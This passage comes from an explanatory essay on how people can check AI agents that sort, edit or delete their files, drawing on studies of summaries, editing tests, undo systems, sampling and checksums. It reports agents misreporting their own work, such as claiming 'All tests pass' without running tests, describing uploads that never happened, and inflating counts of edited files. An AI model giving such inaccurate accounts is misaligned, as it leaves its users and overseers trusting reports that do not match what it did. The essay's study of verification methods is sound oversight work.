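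The blogger had looked at the data, not just the summary. But the deletion count only showed how many files were gone, and checking rows could confirm the addresses in the table but not reveal any that were missing. The rows the blogger chose also came from notes with a single address, which the program had handled correctly.

Some of this may have been bad luck. If each of the 723 rows came from its own note, eight rows picked at random would have led to at least one of the 90 faulty conversions about 65% of the time:

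1 − (633/723)⁸ = 65%

The blogger would still have had to notice the extra address while checking whether the first one was right. Checking any sample of rows could not have led the blogger to a note without an address, because such a note had no row. The blogger accepts that some useful ideas from the notes may still be missing.

Knowing the data would have helped here. Someone who remembered that some notes held several addresses, even without remembering any particular address, could have opened one of those notes and seen the problem at once. Thinking of refunds would have helped in the same way in the silent-error experiment. The memory experiments suggest that people keep this kind of general knowledge longer than details, so an owner might still have it some time after she stops filing. But a second program that didn't share the first one's mistake revealed the error here.

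This account, too, relies only on the blogger's word, but it is more credible than most because the blogger is retracting an earlier conclusion that the agent had been right.

Two other incidents in the same post show how people's knowledge of their data can go out of date even if they forget nothing. The blogger returned to a project after about a month, with notes listing 14 collections of code that still needed converting. Some of these had since become empty, and new ones had appeared. In the other incident, eight agents each converted one collection and reported success, but none of them updated the shared record with all eight results. An owner who read all eight reports would still have had to notice that this step was missing.

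### What agents write about their own work

An owner who no longer knows her files depends more on the agent's summary than one who can compare it with what she remembers. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that summaries of coding sessions referred to about one action in eleven. They also tested how much a reader could work out from a summary alone by asking a language model to read it and list the types of action the agent had taken, such as reading a file, editing one or running a command. They scored each list from 0 to 1, with lower scores for both missing and wrong entries, and the average was 0.20.

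Summaries unavoidably leave things out, but describing something that didn't happen is more worrying. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared 99 claims with the logs by hand. In one session, the agent wrote "All tests pass" when it had searched the test files but never run them. In another, it reported sending changes to a shared server, but the log contained no such command. Some summaries gave precise counts, such as 39 modified files, when the log showed only a few edits.

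Nobody knows how common this is. In the hand check, the log supported only 36 of the 99 claims, but the researchers had drawn these only from claims that a simple text match couldn't settle. They also had a language model judge such claims. Using its verdicts, they found that 35% of claims across the whole collection were unsupported, but the model agreed with the hand check only 56% of the time and mostly erred in the agent's favour. The researchers therefore conclude only that the true figure is probably higher than 35%.

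Many of the unsupported claims they checked were about outcomes rather than actions. If the translator's agent reports that it removed 39 duplicates, she can count the removals in the trace, even if she has forgotten every file. If it reports that everything is now in the right folder, the trace can't confirm it, because the agent had no record of which folder was right. She can check that claim only against what she knows. An owner who has lost her mental model of her files can therefore still check much of what an agent did, but has little basis for judging whether it was what she needed.

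She also can't rely on an agent's departures from its plan as a warning. Agents abandoned an average of 28% of their planned steps, but developers were no more likely to correct the work when the agent departed further from its plan. All of these sessions involved programming, and most used Claude Code, so summaries of office work may be better or worse.

### Twenty rounds of editing

Many routine workflows change the contents of documents, which sorting a folder shouldn't do. The translator might have an agent add each month's jobs to a spreadsheet or update her glossary after every project. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes a test of what happens to a document over many such edits.

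The test, called DELEGATE-52, has a model repeatedly transform a document and then reverse the transformation. If the model makes no mistakes, the original content comes back. Software compares the result with the original, ignoring superficial changes in formatting or style. Strong models lost roughly 19% to 34% of the document's accuracy over 20 rounds of delegated work. With Python code, they lost less than 1% on average.

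If every round did the same amount of damage, a loss of 19% over 20 rounds would be about 1% per round, and a loss of 34% about 2%:

1 − 0.81^(1/20) = 1.0%

1 − 0.66^(1/20) = 2.1%

In practice, the damage is probably spread less evenly. Microsoft describes the errors as sparse but consequential, which suggests that most edits do little harm and a few do a lot. Either way, an owner who compares this month's spreadsheet only with last month's will miss any earlier damage, because both versions contain it. To find it, she needs an older copy or has to remember what the spreadsheet used to contain. For example, if she remembers that a client has paid a higher rate since spring, she could notice the old rate without comparing versions.

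The difference between Python and other material matters because most studies of people checking agents involve programming. If agents preserve code much better than ordinary documents, those studies may lead readers to underestimate the damage agents do to a translator's files.

Microsoft stresses that DELEGATE-52 is a stress test with little human checking between steps. Giving the models basic tools, such as the ability to run Python, didn't eliminate the damage, but commercial products can add their own checks. Microsoft sells such products and published its explanation after the original paper, *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, had caused some discussion, but the limits it describes are real. The explanation gives the range without naming the models behind it, and newer models may do considerably better. The test also doesn't measure whether a file's owner would notice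 the damage, because nobody in it had to find the errors.

### Jobs that went well

Incident reports cover only work that someone complained about. The sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed are closer to ordinary use, because the researchers didn't select them for errors. Of the 355,942 actions, 1,148 (0.3%, or about one for every five sessions) matched a pattern for commands that are hard to reverse, such as deleting a folder and its contents. Most of these commands presumably did what the developer wanted, since programmers often need to delete temporary files. In a separate study of 20,574 coding sessions, which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite, Tang and colleagues found that most misunderstandings between developers and agents wasted people's effort and reduced their trust but caused no damage.

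Wondering About AI's *I tried using Claude Cowork to organize 2,200 files* describes a good experience with a crowded Downloads folder. The blogger reports spending about 20 minutes on a job that had waited for years and that they would never have done by hand. The agent asked several times before deleting anything. It put outdated installers in a folder called "Old_Versions" and six apparent junk files in another called "To_Delete", so the blogger could look through them later. It also found files containing login credentials among the spreadsheets, moved them to a separate folder and recommended storing them somewhere safer.

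In that last case, the agent found a problem that the owner had apparently missed for a long time. Delegation can reveal old filing errors as well as create new ones, and an owner who rarely looks at her files may gain more from delegating than she loses.

But this success is hard to verify. The blogger could see that no loose files remained but doesn't describe checking whether each of the 2,101 files was in a sensible place. A session with an unnoticed error looks like a success to the person writing about it, so accounts of successful filing may leave out such errors, as incident reports do. These errors may not matter much in a folder of old downloads, because the blogger had never opened some of the research papers in it, but they would matter more for the translator's contracts.

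One reader was less satisfied, commenting that an agent had been unable to reverse a reorganisation when asked to. This reader would rather move and delete files by hand after an agent has suggested a folder structure and marked the files that could be deleted, which takes longer but means the owner still handles every file.

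## Tests of ways to keep agents' work checkable

People who choose to move files by hand give up time to stay familiar with them. Other remedies reduce how much the owner needs to know, for example by keeping the originals until she approves the changes. Researchers have tested both approaches, though rarely on people's own files. Two simpler remedies have had disappointing results. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that a clearer trace helped people find errors faster but hardly more accurately. And people who knew that someone had tampered with their file still often accepted the next inserted word.

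### Ten minutes of manual work

The best evidence on how to preserve people's ability to check automation comes from another flight simulation. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had people steer and manage fuel by hand for three 30-minute sessions while an automated routine monitored the engines. In the middle of the second session, everyone in one group took over the engine monitoring for ten minutes and then gave it back. In another group, only people who had done badly at catching the routine's failures took over. The control groups left the monitoring to the routine throughout.

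All the groups caught few failures in their first 40 minutes with the automation. Two groups then switched to manual work for only ten of the 90 minutes, and both caught significantly more failures afterward. Unlike many later trials, this one measured whether people noticed the automation's mistakes.

People probably improved because they paid more attention, since they are unlikely to have forgotten within 40 minutes what an engine failure looks like. The change of routine may also have made them more alert, regardless of what they did during it. The experiment followed them for only another 40 minutes, so it can't show how often a person would have to take back the work over a year.

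If the translator followed the same proportion, she would do about one filing job in nine herself. She might gain more than the participants did, because reopening her contracts and price lists could help her relearn what is in them. A later paper, *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control*, gives some support for this, citing seven publications, including this experiment, as evidence that shifting work between person and machine has benefits such as better awareness and preserved skills.

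Returning work only to the people who need it would save the others time, but it requires knowing who is missing errors. The researchers could count the failures each person missed. The translator rarely finds out what she missed, so she would have to take work back on a fixed schedule.

### Editing the agent's plan

Involving people in the agent's plan takes less work than filing by hand. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this kind of involvement with 248 people and six simulated everyday jobs, such as exchanging currency and setting alarms. Some participants could edit the agent's plan before it started, some could correct each step as the agent carried it out, some could do both, and some could do neither. The plans for three of the jobs had flaws.

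| Share of correct results | No involvement | Corrected steps | Edited the plan | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging currency (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Setting alarms (good plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Planning a trip (good plan) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average of all six jobs | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The currency plan put two transactions into one step. The agent could carry out only one action per step, so it dropped a transaction unless someone split the step, which few people did. For the trip, the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Correcting steps helped, but more than three quarters of the trips still went wrong. People also damaged some good plans by editing them, which is why the alarm results fell.

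He and colleagues asked people whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct result, but didn't count the errors people found. For the jobs that started with a flawed plan, only 3% to 27% of each group judged the plan correctly, and being able to edit it made no consistent difference. These figures somewhat understate how well people judged the plans, since a flawed plan could still work. In one job, the agent correctly paid off a credit card 78% of the time using a plan the researchers had rated as flawed.

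People who did both spent about ten minutes longer on a study designed to take 30 minutes. Involvement also made the work more demanding and lowered people's confidence. The lower confidence wasn't useful, because people didn't judge the results any better.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which was already old, and its rule of one action per step made some otherwise harmless edits harmful. The researchers also chose the participants' tasks. The translator knows things about her folder that the agent doesn't, such as why the glossary has to stay where it is, so she can contribute more to a plan than the participants could. But the study gives little reason to expect that reading and editing a plan will by itself make her better at spotting its mistakes.

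### Questions before, during and after

Several recent trials tested ways to make people think at a particular moment. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested cognitive forcing functions, which are designs that make people stop and think before they can continue. These took the form of questions about a plan, which people answered instead of editing it. The 214 participants reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing jobs, three of which contained a planted error, such as a missing step. One group chose a step and worked out what the AI had assumed. Another chose the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group did neither.

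This trial did measure error detection. The researchers checked from each person's feedback whether they had identified the error, or correctly found none. People who had looked for assumptions gave accurate feedback most often, and those who had answered the what-if question did so least often. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group.

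A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and jobs, put the four groups in exactly the opposite order, with the assumptions group significantly worse than the control group. It also found that people did better on jobs with errors, although the unadjusted figures show they did worse. A coding mistake that swapped right and wrong answers could explain both reversals. In that case the assumptions question helped people find errors, but if the analysis is correct, the question made them worse at it. The trial therefore isn't good evidence for using either question.

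The questions did not significantly increase mental load. People found the what-if question more helpful, but those who answered it did worse than those who looked for assumptions. The translator may therefore prefer the kind of prompt that helps her less.

In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026), 297 people wrote two workplace briefs with AI. For the first brief, about half of them had to state their message, reader and purpose, and then decide how to break down the task, before the AI wrote a draft. They took an average of 27.8 minutes, compared with 16.4 for the others. The group that planned first wrote slightly better briefs but found the AI less helpful.

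Three days later, the researchers asked participants what the briefs had been about. Of those who had planned the first brief this way, 65% could name its topic, compared with 46% of those who had used an ordinary AI chat. For the second brief, which everyone wrote without the planning questions, the figures were 54% and 38%.

The extra time could explain why people remembered the first brief better. Both groups spent about eleven minutes on the second brief, which suggests time wasn't the only reason. But the researchers accepted either topic as a correct answer for either brief, so someone who remembered only the first could get credit for both. Only 159 people answered the follow-up questions, and the true effect could be anywhere from slight to very large.

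The result from Kewenig and colleagues is relevant because it concerns what people still know about delegated work after a few days, though the study didn't test whether they could find errors. The translator could use the same method by telling her agent, before it starts, what each group of documents is for. She would have to think about which price list is current, and might remember it better. Her part of the job would take about 70% longer if the increase were the same as in the trial.

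Another trial, *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026), tried to preserve skill by giving people feedback on how they used AI. In it, 704 people practised fractions and then took a test without AI. Most had an assistant that gave a complete answer only if they asked for it. Some of them received a short note after each problem, describing how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice. Others earned fewer points for a correct answer if they had asked for more help.

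| | Problems on which people asked for the full answer | Correct on the test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | not applicable | 65% |
| Assistant only | 18% | 62% |
| Assistant and feedback | 13% | 67% |
| Assistant and reduced points | 15% | 58% |
| Assistant, feedback and reduced points | 10% | 64% |

The feedback roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for a full answer and raised the odds of a correct test answer by about half. Both effects were barely statistically significant. The reduced points had no significant effect on either outcome. People who received feedback did about as well on the test as those who had practised without AI, so the feedback may have prevented a loss but didn't produce a clear gain.

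File software could give similar feedback, such as telling the translator that she had opened none of the 1,900 files her agent moved. It is unknown whether that would make her open any. Participants in the trial were practising fractions for a test they knew was coming, and Maier and colleagues didn't measure whether they could spot errors in the assistant's answers. The trial is more relevant to skills such as comparing two contracts than to remembering why both contracts exist.

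### Changes that wait for approval

An owner has less need to notice an error immediately if she can still undo it. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux filesystem (the part of an operating system that stores and tracks files), to limit the kinds of damage they had found in the 290 reports they collected.

When an agent edits, moves or deletes a file, YoloFS stores the change in a separate layer and leaves the original alone. The agent keeps working in a folder that appears to include the change. The user can then review the changes and either reject them or commit them to the real files.

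YoloFS also saves snapshots of the folder at different points in the agent's work. The agent can use them to see how each command changed the files and go back if something went wrong. Going back doesn't erase the history, so the user can still see the mistakes that the agent reversed. Holding back changes can't stop an agent from reading a password and sending it to somebody, so the system also restricts access to sensitive files, with rules that users can adjust while the agent works.

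Existing undo functions often reverse only part of an agent's work. In an earlier version of their paper, Zhong and colleagues compared six major agent programs. One had no undo function, and three could undo only what the agent had done with the program's built-in file tools. Those tools generally can't move, copy or rename files, so agents use ordinary system commands instead. Sorting a folder is mostly moving and renaming, so such an undo function would miss most of the translator's filing.

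The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking step did hidden damage. In eight, agents noticed the damage and reversed it. In the other three, the harmful changes looked to the agent like part of the job. YoloFS held these changes back too, so a user could still reject them, but would first have to recognise them as harmful. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded 99% of the time, the same as without it, and interrupted the user less often.

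Filing errors often resemble the three remaining cases. When the translator asked her agent to remove duplicates, it removed a contract that looked like one. When she asked it to sort her files, it moved the glossary to "Reference". An agent that inspects the effects of these commands will find what it intended. The eight successes out of 11 may therefore give too favourable a picture for personal folders, where recognising an error more often depends on what the owner knows.

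Holding changes back gives the translator time to check them, but she still has to work out what to look for. She could treat a list of 1,900 moves as one very long permission prompt and approve it after reading the first page. YoloFS also protects the originals only until she commits the changes, so she will still need a backup if she finds an error later.

A system like this would also make it safe to test how well the owner checks changes. The software could add a known mistake to the waiting changes, such as moving her current lease to the wrong folder, and see whether she rejects it. She would then have a score for her checking, which she otherwise lacks. If she did badly, she could go back to filing by hand for a while. No published trial appears to have tried this with people's own files.

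### Sixty files out of 2,000

An owner who can't check everything can open a random sample. Suppose the translator draws 60 of her 2,000 files at random and finds nothing wrong. If the agent got a share *p* of the files wrong, the chance of a clean sample of *n* files is about (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample is usually taken to be the one that would produce it 5% of the time:

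(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If she checks 60 files and finds no errors, the error rate could still be 3/60, or 5%, which would mean nearly 100 errors in the folder. A clean sample would reassure her that the agent hadn't misfiled a quarter of her documents, but not that her lease is right.

In fact, her agent made seven errors. Each has a 3% chance of being in the sample, so the chance that the sample contains at least one is only about 19%:

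1 − 0.97⁷ = 19%

Larger samples help, but slowly. The times below assume that she spends 30 seconds on each file.

| Files opened | Time | Chance of reaching at least one of the seven errors | Average number of errors reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 minutes | 19% | 0.2 |
| 200 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 52% | 0.7 |
| 700 | 5 hours 50 minutes | 95% | 2.5 |
| 2,000 | 16 hours 40 minutes | 100% | 7 |

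She has to draw the sample from a list of the files as they were before the agent started. If she draws it from the finished folder, she can't pick the guarantee or the contract, because neither is there any more.

These figures also assume that she recognises every error she sees. If she recognises only half, because she has forgotten which documents count, finding no errors in 60 files is only as informative as finding none in a perfect check of 30, and the highest plausible error rate rises from 5% to 10%. Sampling reduces the number of files she has to open, but a clean result is weaker evidence if she knows less about them.

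Random samples are better for judging an agent over time than for finding the errors in one folder. Suppose an office's agent files 2,000 documents a month and makes seven errors each month. If someone checks a random 60 documents each month and recognises every error, they have about a 92% chance of finding at least one over a year. That would show the office that its agent makes mistakes, but the office would still miss about 97% of them.

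### Every file, but only its contents

A manifest, unlike a sample, covers all 2,000 files. If it records each file's location as well as its checksum, a program can distinguish files that were only moved or renamed from files whose contents changed or disappeared.

This comparison would be short for the translator because only 11 files had contents that no longer exist anywhere in her folder: the nine near-copies, the overwritten guarantee and the complete version of the invoice spreadsheet. If she opens those 11 in a backup, she can find three of the seven errors. A random sample of 60 files would find an average of 0.2.

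She still needs the backup, because a manifest shows that a file is gone but doesn't keep a copy of it. She has to make the first list before the agent starts and keep it where the agent can't change it. The program that compares the lists should be separate from the agent, because agents sometimes misreport their own work.

The four silent errors don't stand out in this comparison because the documents are intact and appear among the many other files that were moved or renamed. A random sample of 60 of the remaining files would probably miss them too.

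Manifests work best when the agent isn't supposed to change the contents of documents. If it adds each month's jobs to a spreadsheet, the checksum will change whether it added them correctly or deleted half the old entries. The translator would then need a program that checks that last month's rows are still there.

### A second AI as checker

Unlike a manifest, a second AI system can check the contents of the documents. It could notice that the file "Lease 2025" has no signature, that the tax form has someone else's first name on it, or that two similar contracts contain different rates. It could also compare the first agent's report with the log and the folder. It doesn't get tired, so it can check every file this way.

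A checker will be less useful if it shares the first agent's assumptions. The blogger whose agent lost 196 web addresses found them with a separately written program that read the notes differently. A checker that receives only the first agent's plan and report may accept both, as people did with sensible-looking traces. It should have the original files and the translator's request instead.

Even then, the checker can't determine which of two price lists she sends to clients if no file records it. It might find that her translation program opens the glossary from the old folder, but only if it can read the program's settings and something leads it to look there. If she wrote down a few such facts before the first agent started, the checker could compare the finished folder with her note, whether or not the first agent had followed it. She would have to write the note while she still remembers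 these facts, and update it when she sends out a new price list.
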